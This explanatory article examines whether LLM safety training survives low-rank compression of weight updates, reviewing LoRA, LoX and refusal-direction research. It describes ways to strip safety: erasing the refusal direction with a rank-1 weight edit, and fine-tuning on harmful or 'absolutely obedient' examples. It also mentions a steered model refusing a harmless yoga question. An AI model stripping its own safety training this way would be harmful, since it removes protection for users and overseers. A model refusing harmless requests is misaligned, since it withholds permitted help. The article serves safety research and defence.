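# What safety behavior is lost when fine-tuning updates are compressed to low rank

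## Background: weight updates, singular directions and safety measures

A large language model computes its output using weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in matrices. Training sets these weights in two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a model that continues whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples, then adapts the model for use, for example as an assistant that follows instructions and refuses to explain how to build a bomb.

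Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so anyone who has the pretrained model can store a fine-tuned version as the difference between the two sets of weights. They can shrink that difference by keeping only its strongest components. Engineers usually judge the result by its scores in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. But the difference also includes the changes that taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and compression that preserves mathematics scores might not preserve those refusals.

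### How fine-tuning produces a refusal

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects requests with good answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. For safety, the requests are harmful questions and the good answers are refusals. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) applies this safety training to models that reason step by step, because training models to reason this way often makes them less safe.

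Preference training works from comparisons instead. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to talk with a model and choose between two responses at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better response. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke the model and picked the worse response. The team trained a second model to predict these choices and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that a model trained on both kinds of data was significantly more harmless than one trained on helpfulness data alone. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs without the second model, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

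Developers now run several of these stages in a row. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the recipe for Olmo 3, an openly documented model, has 2.1 million SFT examples followed by 150 thousand preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of Olmo 3's safety datasets, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs, while logic puzzles supply 159,882 examples. All of this data changes the same weights, and nothing marks which part of the change produces refusals.

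The effect on behavior is still large. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. An automated judge labeled 39.0% of the pretrained model's answers unsafe. SFT on the instruction-following branch lowered this to 3.0%, DPO raised it, and reinforcement learning brought it back down to 3.9%, so nearly all of this model's safety improvement came from SFT.

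### The update, and why anyone compresses it

Take one weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. The weight update, or delta, is the difference:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{start}}$$

A model has one weight update for each of its matrices. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) measured 168 of these updates in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba. Across seven released pairs of pretrained and instruction-tuned models, it found updates between 1% and 13% of the size of the weights they modify.

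Developers compress fine-tuning updates to reduce the cost of storing and serving models. Fine-tuned models made up 99.1% of model storage on the sharing site Hugging Face by 2025, according to *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and nearly every one is closely related to another model on the site. Serving the models is harder than storing them, because a company that offers hundreds of customized models has to load each full checkpoint and keep it in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU). *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) describes this burden as particularly heavy where new variants arrive often.

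Delta compression keeps one full copy of the starting model plus a small file for each variant. If a model has size $M$ and each compressed update has size $\rho M$, then $K$ variants need $(1+\rho K)M$ instead of $KM$. At $\rho = 1/8$, sixteen variants fit in the space of three. In *D-QRELO*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tried this with versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. Four uncompressed models took 63 gigabytes, and eight did not fit. With compression, sixteen took just under 63 gigabytes.

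### Singular directions, energy and stable rank

Low-rank compression rests on the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces in order of size:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r \ge 0$$

Each $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 in the space of the matrix's inputs, each $u_i$ is a vector of length 1 in the space of its outputs, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is a strength. The $v_i$ stand at right angles to one another, and so do the $u_i$. The rank of the matrix is the number of singular values above zero. An input $x$ then produces

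$$\Delta W x = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, (v_i \cdot x)\, u_i$$

The term $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$ takes the part of the input that lies along $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$, and adds that much of $u_i$ to the output. A "singular direction" of an update is the pair of vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$.

Top-k truncation keeps the first $k$ terms of the sum and discards the rest, called the tail. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, but storing its top 16 directions takes only 131,088 numbers, less than 1% as many.

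The usual account of what truncation costs runs through energy, the sum of the squared singular values, which is also the sum of the squared entries of the matrix:

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i^2, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{E}, \qquad \text{stable rank} = \frac{E}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{1}{p_1}$$

Here $p_i$ is the energy share of direction $i$. Stable rank is near 1 when a single direction dominates and grows as the energy spreads out. Truncating $\Delta W$ to rank $k$ leaves a squared error of $\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2$, the smallest possible for any matrix of that rank. Longer training increases the absolute error. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on 100 thousand and then on 14 million mathematics examples, the average singular value rose sevenfold. If every singular value grew by that factor, truncating to the same rank would leave 49 times the squared error.

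Fine-tuning updates have a few strong directions and a very long tail of weak ones. In Altaf's SFT update of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the top direction held 4.2% of the energy on average, against 0.6% in a random matrix of the same shape. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model to make it refuse, and found stable ranks of roughly 40 to 100 in most layers, which means the top direction held between 1% and 2.5% of the energy. These updates are still much more concentrated than noise, since a random square matrix with 5,000 rows has a stable rank near 1,250.

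A direction with 4% of an update's energy does not necessarily account for 4% of its effect on behavior. Suppose an update has one singular value of 10 and 900 singular values of 1. Its energy is $10^2 + 900 \times 1^2 = 1{,}000$. The top direction holds 100 of that, or 10%, and the stable rank is 10. Truncating to $k=1$ therefore discards 90% of the energy, but not necessarily 90% of the effect on behavior.

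If an input of length 1 points along $v_1$, the full and truncated updates both add $10u_1$ to the output, so truncation loses nothing. If it points along $v_2$, the full update adds $u_2$ but the truncated update adds zero. For an input halfway between the two directions, truncation keeps 100/101, or about 99%, of the squared length of the full update's output.

A direction's share of the energy equals its average share of the squared response only if inputs spread evenly over all 901 directions, and there is no reason to expect the inputs inside a language model to do so. If harmful requests reliably produce a component along $v_1$, and refusal depends on the response to it, then a tenth of the energy is enough to produce the whole refusal. If they instead produce components scattered over the tail, truncation removes the response completely, even though each discarded singular value was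 only a tenth of the largest.

Altaf showed the same thing on a real model. The pretrained Qwen3-0.6B solves 59.5% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test. When Altaf added an update with the same singular values as the model's real post-training update but with random directions, accuracy fell to 5.8%. The real update produces a working assistant that scores 64.5%, though with a different prompt format. Both updates have the same energy, energy shares and stable rank.

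### Three operations called low-rank compression

Writers use the phrase for three different things, and evidence about one of them does not carry over to the others without argument.

| Operation | What has low rank | When the limit applies | What remains at rank 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | the update | during training | the starting model |
| Truncating an update | the update | after training | the starting model |
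| Truncating a weight matrix | the whole matrix | after training | an empty matrix |

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way of training. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weights $W_0$ and trained two thin matrices beside them, so that the layer computes with

$$W' = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $\alpha$ sets the scale. The update $BA$ can never exceed rank $r$. On GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank as high as 12,288, a rank of one or two could be enough. A hundred adapted copies of that model would take about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Safety training often takes this form too, and *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) calls LoRA a standard for it.

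LoRA limits the update to rank $r$ from the first step, so training has to fit what it learns from the data into $r$ directions, and it often succeeds. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, and in reinforcement learning it did so even at rank 1. It fell behind when the dataset exceeded the capacity of the low-rank matrices.

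Truncating a finished update is a different matter, because full fine-tuning was free to use as many directions as it liked. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, draw this line themselves. They treat LoRA as compression during fine-tuning, and they found low-rank approximation afterwards difficult, since the deltas of fully fine-tuned models had fairly high rank. (Their own method keeps every direction and stores only the sign of each entry, with one scale factor per matrix.)

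In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's refusal training, LoRA at rank 1 made reasoning models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, yet full fine-tuning on the same refusals produced updates with stable ranks of 40 to 100. A rank-1 solution therefore existed, but full fine-tuning did not find it. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) also report in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different singular structure. These results leave open whether the full update can be compressed to something like the LoRA solution. The answer depends partly on intrinsic dimension, the number of trainable coordinates a task needs.

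The third operation ignores the update altogether and approximates the entire fine-tuned matrix. *LSSF* (2026) gives one version, which looks for the matrix $\widehat{W}$ of rank at most $r$ that minimizes

$$\lVert WX - \widehat{W}X \rVert_F^2$$

where $X$ holds the inputs that reach the layer. The approximation therefore concentrates on directions that real inputs use. What it discards, however, includes pretrained knowledge along with anything fine-tuning added, and the order of the directions mostly reflects pretraining. A theorem of Weyl's implies that adding $\Delta W$ can shift no singular value of $W$ by more than the largest singular value of $\Delta W$. When Altaf compared Qwen3-0.6B before and after post-training, a standard measure of the rank of $W$ had changed by 0.13%. A direction that is prominent in the update can be quite inconspicuous in the full matrix.

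### Why the starting model matters

Shrinking an update pulls the weights back toward the model it starts from. At $k=0$ only the starting model is left.

When a chat model's update starts at the pretrained model, compressing it is a safety risk because it moves the weights toward a model without safety training. Compression errs on the side of safety if, for example, a bank fine-tunes a finished chat model on its own correspondence and stores the update relative to that chat model. Compressing this update to the same rank removes some of what the model learned from the correspondence and moves the weights toward the original chat model, which refuses harmful requests.

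The bank could also store the same model relative to the pretrained weights. The update would then be a sum,

$$\Delta W = \Delta W_{\text{safety}} + \Delta W_{\text{bank}}$$

and the top directions of a sum are not in general the top directions of either part. A strong enough change from the bank's training could push safety directions down into the tail.

In practice nobody picks the starting model with safety in mind. Lan and colleagues compressed five variants of Qwen2.5-3B, saving 29% of the space when they compressed each against the pretrained model and 47% when they compressed each against its closest relative. Their system is lossless, so the choice of starting model affects only file size. With a lossy method such as truncation, it would also determine which model the compressed version reverts toward. The right starting model is often unknown, since only 25.8% of about 2.75 million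 Hugging Face repositories had usable information about their base model in March 2026.

Computing an update from the wrong base weights can be hard to notice. Altaf found that the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B was not fine-tuned from the main release of its base model, and that the two sets of weights are uncorrelated. The difference between them still looked like an ordinary fine-tuning update. Its stable rank was 7.7% of the maximum, compared with 8.0% for the update from the correct starting point.

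Pretrained models can refuse some harmful requests even without safety training. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before any such training, Llama-3-8B refused 48% of harmful requests, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. A truncated update that leaves Llama-3-8B refusing half of these requests has therefore preserved almost none of the effect of safety training. A fairer measure is the retained gain, which is the compressed model's score minus the starting model's, divided by the gain from full fine-tuning. For example, if someone compressed the SFT version of Olmo 3 and found an unsafe rate of 21%, the retained gain would be half, because 21% is midway between the starting model's 39% and the SFT model's 3%.

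### Refusal, harmlessness and honesty

"Safety" covers at least three behaviors here, and each has its own test.

Refusal means that the model declines a harmful request. The standard material is AdvBench, a list of such requests, and there are two ways to score it. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model explicitly declines. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share that get a harmful response, so lower is safer. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, for instance, ran the first 100 AdvBench requests and had a GPT model grade the responses. They also built a measure of rank on top of ASR. Their effective rank is the smallest $k$ at which the truncated update brings ASR to within 0.01 of the fully aligned model's. This is a fact about behavior, unlike stable rank, which depends on the singular values alone. (Other authors use "effective rank" for an entropy formula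 that involves no behavior at all.)

Refusal rate and ASR need not add up to 100%. When Yu and colleagues disabled the small set of neurons that carried refusal in their three pretrained models, refusal rates on the HarmBench test fell to between 0 and 0.63%, and ASR rose to between 88% and 91%. Roughly one response in ten was therefore neither a refusal nor harmful, perhaps because it was evasive or useless. Despite its name, the "refusal accuracy" in *Olmo 3* (2025) measures how often attacks fail, not how often the model refuses. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports the safety of responses and the refusal rate in separate columns.

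Harmlessness is broader, since a response can do damage even when the request isn't plainly harmful. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether each response is harmless. Under the instructions printed in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the judge checks whether a response is offensive or discriminatory, aids a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice without care. Other judges apply narrower standards. Latif and colleagues looked only for substantive help with the harmful request, though they checked the model's visible reasoning as well as its final answer. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a specialized classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, on 310 requests from the StrongREJECT set. Percentages from different judges are not comparable, and it is unclear how well any of these tests would detect a partial loss of safety.

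Honesty is the safety behavior that existing measures cover least. The usual test is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. It measures only whether a model gives or selects true answers, so its score doesn't distinguish ignorance from deceit. Safety training has also rarely targeted honesty directly. Bai and colleagues say that they did not focus on it, although their larger models still improved on TruthfulQA. The gain from training tends to be small. Liu and colleagues report that Llama 2-7B scores 38.96 before chat training and 45.32 after it, so compressing that update puts about six points of honesty at risk, compared with 36 points of harmlessness for the Olmo 3 update.

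## The case that refusal survives in a few leading directions

Of the three safety behaviors, refusal has the best evidence of surviving low-rank compression. Perin and colleagues, who introduced the effective-rank measure, make the strongest case, arguing that the top few singular directions of a safety update contain what makes a model safe and that the lowest directions are probably noisy.

The view is plausible because refusal training may not have to teach a model much. A pretrained model can already recognize a request for a bomb recipe, and some pretrained models refuse a third or more of harmful requests. Chat models also represent harmfulness and refusal separately, according to research that *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) summarizes. So training may only need to connect this existing recognition to a stock reply, which a single singular direction can do because it links one input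 pattern to one output pattern.

If this is right, an engineer could discard more than 99% of the numbers in a safety update without making the model more dangerous. Strengthening the few directions that remain might make the model safer. Perin and colleagues tested both ideas.

### Cutting a safety update to six directions

The team trained all-round safety into the pretrained Llama-2-7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, the human comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected. They trained several versions on between 22,500 and 65,600 comparisons, and trained Mistral-7B-v0.3 on the smallest and largest amounts. All but one of these models had an ASR of 0% on 100 AdvBench requests, and the exception had 1%.

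They then measured each update from the pretrained model, cut it to rank $k$ in every weight matrix, and added it back:

$$W_k = W_{\text{base}} + U_k U_k^\top \Delta W$$

Here the columns of $U_k$ are the first $k$ output directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$ of the update. Perin and colleagues call this a projection, but it is the same thing as top-$k$ truncation. Since the $u_i$ stand at right angles, $U_k U_k^\top$ leaves $u_i$ unchanged when $i \le k$ and turns it into zero otherwise. Therefore

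$$U_k U_k^\top \Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i \,(U_k U_k^\top u_i)\, v_i^\top = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

This makes the experiment a direct test of truncation, with the pretrained model as the starting model and ASR as the measured behavior.

Of the ranks tested ($k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6$ and $8$), safety came back at rank 3 for most of the models and at rank 6 for the Llama model with 65.6 thousand comparisons. Storing six directions of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes 0.3% of the space needed for the full matrix.

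The criterion for "came back" is strict about the number of successful attacks but loose about what counts as one. The rise in ASR must stay below 0.01, which with 100 requests allows no extra successful attacks. The judge, GPT-4o mini, scored each response from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counted as a successful attack, which excluded 4s as well as useless or garbled responses. The judge's scores also vary between runs, so Perin and colleagues warn that the effective rank is not a fixed number. And 100 requests are too few to rule out a failure rate of a few percent.

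These leading directions hold only a small part of the update's energy. Perin and colleagues report the size of the truncated update divided by the size of the whole update, averaged over all weight matrices. Size here means the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the energy, so squaring the ratio gives an energy share. For the Llama model with 65.6 thousand comparisons:

| Directions kept | Norm ratio | Approximate energy share |
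|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.387 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.610 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.805 | 65% |
| 2,000 | 0.964 | 93% |

(Squaring an average gives a slightly lower figure than averaging the squares, so the true mean shares are at least this high.) The top six directions hold at least 60% of the energy in the top ten, so restoring this model's ASR to 0% took roughly 9% to 15% of its update's energy. The other 85% or more made no difference on this test. An engineer who chose the rank to keep 90% of the energy would have stored well over 500 directions.

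It is unclear how the effective rank grows with the amount of safety training. For Llama it rose from 3 to 6 as the number of comparisons nearly tripled, but for Mistral it stayed at 3. Developers now use far more post-training data than this, over several stages, and the updates they ship combine safety with mathematics, coding and instruction-following. The top few directions of such an update may reflect these other skills more than refusal. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and neither model has more than about 7 billion parameters.

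Perin and colleagues also used the same $k$ for every matrix, though some matrices probably matter much more than others. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied weight matrices from safety-trained models into counterparts without that training to see which ones transferred refusal. Matrices from the MLP blocks, which process each token's vector separately, recovered at least 2.7 times as much refusal as matrices from the attention blocks, which move information between tokens. That suggests an engineer could save space by giving MLP updates a higher rank than attention updates. However, the effects of the copied blocks were not additive, and copying more blocks sometimes reduced refusal. A rank that works for each matrix on its own may therefore fail when all the matrices are truncated together, and only a behavioral test of the complete model can show whether it does.

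### Strengthening the directions that remain

Perin and colleagues wanted to make safety training harder to undo, not to save storage. Fine-tuning a safe model often weakens its refusals even when the new data is harmless, and they suspected that this happens because fine-tuning counteracts the top directions of the safety update.

To check, they fine-tuned the Llama models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and measured how much of the combined update still lay in the safety update's top ten output directions. For the model with 22.5 thousand comparisons, the norm ratio fell from 0.431 to 0.170, and ASR rose from 0% to 53%. For the model with 65.6 thousand, the ratio fell from 0.387 to 0.218, and ASR rose only to 15%. These ASR figures come from the appendix's norm-ratio table. The main text gives 33% and 15% for the same two models, and the table comparing Llama with Mistral gives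 47% and 11%. In all three versions, the model with more safety training had the lower ASR after fine-tuning.

The falling ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would fall even if fine-tuning left the safety directions untouched. Fine-tuning on mathematics adds energy in new directions, which makes the combined update larger and the safety directions' share of it smaller. The correlation with ASR is also based on only four models.

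Before the mathematics training, the Llama models all had an ASR of 0% or 1%. Afterwards, their ASR ranged from 15% to 53%. So models that look equally safe on AdvBench can differ a lot in how easily they lose that safety. The effective-rank test measured truncated models only on AdvBench, before any further training, so we can't tell from its ASR of 0% whether a model truncated to rank 6 would keep its safety under further training as well as the full model or lose it much more easily.

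The remedy that Perin and colleagues propose, low-rank extrapolation or LoX, adds an extra helping of the leading directions:

$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W + \alpha\, U_k U_k^\top \Delta W$$

They set $k$ to the effective rank and usually set $\alpha$ to 1.25, which multiplies each leading singular value by 2.25 and leaves the tail as it was. They then fine-tuned the Llama model with 65.6 thousand comparisons on five datasets, with and without this step. The ASR figures below come from their main comparison of the two:

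| Fine-tuning data | ASR without LoX | ASR with LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 52% | 7% |
| Identity shifting (10 examples of an "absolutely obedient" agent) | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| Pure Bad (100 harmful examples) | 63% | 9% |

Changing a few directions clearly had a large effect on safety. The identity-shifting result is unreliable because it averages three runs with attack success rates of 12%, 38% and 77%. On the Llama model with less safety training, LoX raised the success rate of the identity-shifting attack from 69.3% to 81.3%.

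The experiment most relevant to the tail varied how many directions LoX strengthens (6, 100, 500 or all). Strengthening six gave the lowest ASR after Alpaca training. Six and 100 both gave 0% after GSM8K training, and 100 gave the lowest ASR against identity shifting, at 7.3%. Strengthening all directions with $\alpha = 1.25$ made the model produce meaningless text, which Perin and colleagues attribute to noise in the lowest directions.

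A simpler explanation is that strengthening every direction changes the weights more. At the same $\alpha$, the full-rank addition is more than two and a half times as large as the rank-6 addition, because the leading directions make up less than 0.39 of the update's norm. The larger change could break a model even if the tail contained no noise.

Results at lower strength also suggest that the tail contributes to safety. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the identity-shifting attack succeeded less often as LoX strengthened more directions: 97.6% of the time with six, 77% with 100, 69.3% with 500 and 51% with all of them. The order reversed at $\alpha = 1$, where the attack succeeded 84.7% of the time with all directions and 46.7% with six. This is one attack on one model, but it doesn't fit the idea that everything below the first few directions is noise.

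LoX also reduces response quality somewhat. Before any further fine-tuning, a GPT judge rated the Llama model's helpfulness at 2.08 out of 5 without LoX, 1.79 with it, and 1.53 when all directions were strengthened by the same factor. The factuality scores, in the same order, were 2.50, 2.33, and 1.93. Some replies to harmful requests shrank to "None" or "No such thing," which count as safe but are not good refusals from a user's point of view. Most of the loss disappeared after further fine-tuning. GSM8K accuracy was 36.47% with LoX and 37.07% without, and helpfulness after Dolly training was slightly higher with LoX.

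### The refusal direction

The idea that refusal might be this simple became prominent in 2024, with a finding about activations. As a language model processes a token, it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the residual stream for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

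$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They computed this vector at every layer and at several token positions, and kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate instructions. They scaled it to length 1, giving $\hat r$, and erased it from the residual stream by replacing every vector $x$ with $x - \hat r \hat r^\top x$.

In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, this largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding $r$ made models refuse even harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

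The erasure can be built into the weights permanently. For every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, Arditi and colleagues substituted

$$W' = W - \hat r\,(\hat r^\top W)$$

The change is one column times one row, so it has rank 1. It raised Qwen 7B's attack success rate on the 159 HarmBench test requests from 7% to 79%. It raised Llama-2-7B's rate from 0% to 23% with the standard system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation), and to 80% without it.

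Removing refusal with a rank-1 edit only partly supports the view that safety training is a low-rank change, though it is often taken as support for it. The edit shows that refusal depends on one direction in the residual stream, but not that training produced refusal with a rank-1 update. The matrices may use many singular directions to detect whether a request is harmful, then write the result along $\hat r$. Deleting $\hat r$ would disable all of that at once, whereas compression has to preserve the directions used for detection.

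Later research also suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons or because the model lacks an ability, and found them geometrically distinct. Yet steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. When the researchers removed directions instead of adding them, several components of refusal remained. These results still leave refusal fairly low-dimensional.

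### Why repeated openings might concentrate refusal

Labunets (2026) proposes in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* that refusal is concentrated in a few directions because refusals in training data tend to start the same way. If thousands of examples begin with "I'm sorry", they all push the model toward the same first token.

Suppose we have $N$ harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. The matrix $E$ has one row per request and one column per token in the model's vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of its refusal's first token and zeros elsewhere. Let $c_k$ be the number of refusals that start with token $k$.

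No row has a 1 in two columns, so the columns of $E$ stand at right angles to one another, and $E^\top E$ is a diagonal matrix with the counts $c_k$ on its diagonal. The singular values of $E$ are therefore $\sqrt{c_k}$. Its energy is the sum of the counts, which is $N$, and its largest squared singular value is the largest count. So

$$\text{stable rank}(E) = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

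where $f_k = c_k/N$ is the frequency of token $k$. If all 80 refusals in a dataset begin with "I", the stable rank is $80/80 = 1$. If four openings are equally common, with 20 refusals each, it is $80/20 = 4$. A few rare alternatives make little difference: if 56 refusals begin with "I" and three other openings have eight each, the stable rank is only $80/56 \approx 1.4$.

The next step is from these targets to the training signal. For request $i$ with first refusal token $r_i$, the gradient of the training loss at the model's last layer is

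$$g_i = -w_{r_i} + \sum_k p_{ik}\, w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the vector the output layer associates with token $k$, and $p_{ik}$ is the probability the model currently gives that token. Gradient descent moves the activation in the direction $-g_i$, toward $w_{r_i}$ and away from what the model would otherwise have written. When every refusal starts with the same token, the pull toward $w_{r_i}$ is the same for every request. The second term varies between requests and can make the gradients less alike, so their stable rank needn't equal that of $E$.

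Labunets works with activations, but a similar argument applies to weights. If $x_i$ is the input to a weight matrix and $g_i$ the gradient at its output, one step of plain gradient descent changes the matrix by

$$-\eta \sum_i g_i x_i^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If every $g_i$ is a multiple of one vector, this change has rank 1, however varied the requests are. If the $g_i$ span four directions, it has rank at most 4. Real training takes thousands of steps, includes the later tokens of each refusal, and normally uses optimizers that rescale each weight's gradient separately, which can raise the rank. So the argument explains why refusal training might produce a few strong directions, but not why the rest of the update should be unimportant.

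Labunets tested the account on OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. In one experiment, Labunets paired 80 harmful requests with refusals drawn from pools of 1 to 16 different openings and computed the gradients without updating the model. More openings gave gradients with a higher stable rank, from the last layer back to the middle layers where refusal is easiest to disrupt. The stable rank roughly doubled between the last layer and layer 7.

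Another experiment used groups of 80 requests, chosen so that their refusals in an existing safety dataset had between 1 and 16 different openings. Groups with more openings produced activations with a higher stable rank. With the refusal direction erased, the model's responses were also less harmful in those groups than in the others, although the effect on the refusal rate was slight. The requests differed between the groups, so something other than the openings could explain this result.

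The third experiment is the most convincing because it varied the training and kept the requests the same. Labunets fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common refusal openings. The model had not refused these questions before, so Labunets could observe refusal as it formed. Labunets compared the versions at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. Versions with more openings had activations of higher stable rank and lost less of their refusal when Labunets erased the refusal direction. The largest drop in refusal from erasure at any point in training was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16.

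Labunets did not truncate any weight updates, but the account leads to a testable prediction that a model trained on varied refusals should need a higher rank to keep them. If so, developers who vary refusals to protect an open model against this attack would also make its safety harder to compress.

However, the account doesn't directly explain the LoX results. It covers supervised training on written refusals, and Labunets states that it doesn't cover DPO. In LoX, Perin and colleagues used DPO, which compares whole responses. Their updates might be concentrated for a related reason, since preferred responses to harmful requests could also share openings, but neither paper checks this.

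### Gradients and activations are not finished updates

Evidence from somewhat newer models also points to low rank, though none of it comes from truncating a finished safety update. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) undid the safety training of Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful examples, which raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 95.5%. Fine-tuning on one refusal then lowered the rate to 0%.

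To explain this, they decomposed the gradient from a single refusal. The top ten directions held 75% of the energy in Llama-2-7B, 85% in Llama-3.1-8B, 88% in Mistral-7B and 90% in Qwen2.5-7B. Adding only the leading directions of this gradient to a damaged model also restored its safety. According to the main text, 20 directions were enough, while an appendix reports that refusal nearly matched its original level at 50.

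These energy shares are far higher than the 15% in the top ten directions of the LoX update. Part of the gap comes from comparing a single example's gradient with a finished update. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum with one rank-1 term per token, so a single short example cannot produce a high-rank gradient. A finished update adds up thousands of such gradients from different examples at different stages of training. The task was also easier because Zhang and colleagues repaired models that had already learned to refuse, and a small change may be enough to restore a behavior that fine-tuning has suppressed but not erased.

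*LSSF* comes closer to compressing an update. It fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B chat models on 500 harmful examples and takes the difference between the safe and unsafe weights as a safety update. It then projects this update onto a limited set of directions and adds the result to models that had lost their refusals during other fine-tuning. Refusal rates on AdvBench rose from 4–21% to at least 99%.

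But the method chooses its directions from the model's activations on harmful requests rather than from the update's singular directions, and it can also strengthen the leading ones. The number of directions it keeps varies widely. At one setting, the retained share of the full rank differed by more than 30 percentage points between two matrices in the same layer. The evidence supports the claim that refusal doesn't depend on every part of a safety update, but not that three or six directions are enough.

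Measurements of activations at first seem to support this case more strongly. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) compared the residual streams of pretrained and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B on 200 harmful requests. Between 12 and 17 directions, out of more than 3,500, accounted for 95% of the difference. Erasing the leading directions reduced refusal, while erasing random ones had little effect. Erasing one direction was enough to stop Gemma refusing, but Qwen still refused about half of the requests after three were erased.

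Nakamura gives two reasons for caution. First, low rank is not specific to safety, since ordinary contrasts such as English versus French also occupy few directions. Second, the largest directions don't always matter most. In Llama, erasing the largest direction lowered refusal from 97% to 84%, but refusal was 99% after erasing only the second largest. Top-$k$ truncation keeps the largest directions, so if weight updates behave the same way, it could keep a direction that doesn't affect refusal and discard a smaller one that affects it a lot.

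Even a perfectly one-dimensional change in activations does not determine the rank of the weight update. If harmful requests all reach a weight matrix as nearly the same vector, the update changes the output for all of them in nearly the same way, so activation measurements would show one refusal direction whatever the rank of $\Delta W$. That change might come almost entirely from the top three singular directions, or it might be the sum of small contributions from several hundred directions, most of which truncation to rank 3 would remove.

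## The case that the discarded tail carries behavior that matters

Engineers who compress a fine-tuned model usually check one or two scores, which can stay steady while the model's behavior changes. Sun and Troitskii (2026) show this most clearly in *Shortcuts in the Tail*. When they truncated the weight updates of models fine-tuned to classify text, accuracy barely changed, while an unwanted behavior the models had learned in fine-tuning weakened by up to about two thirds. The experiment did not involve safety, but if truncation can weaken one learned behavior and leave another in place, it might also weaken some of the behavior learned in safety training.

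### Shortcuts that fade while accuracy holds

A classifier learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that merely tends to accompany the right answer in its training data. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, mentions of identity groups often occur in toxic comments. A model trained on it may treat any such mention as a sign of toxicity and misjudge harmless comments. In three other datasets, the shortcut is word overlap. The model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), or whether evidence supports a claim (FEVER), and the answer is more often yes when the two texts share many words.

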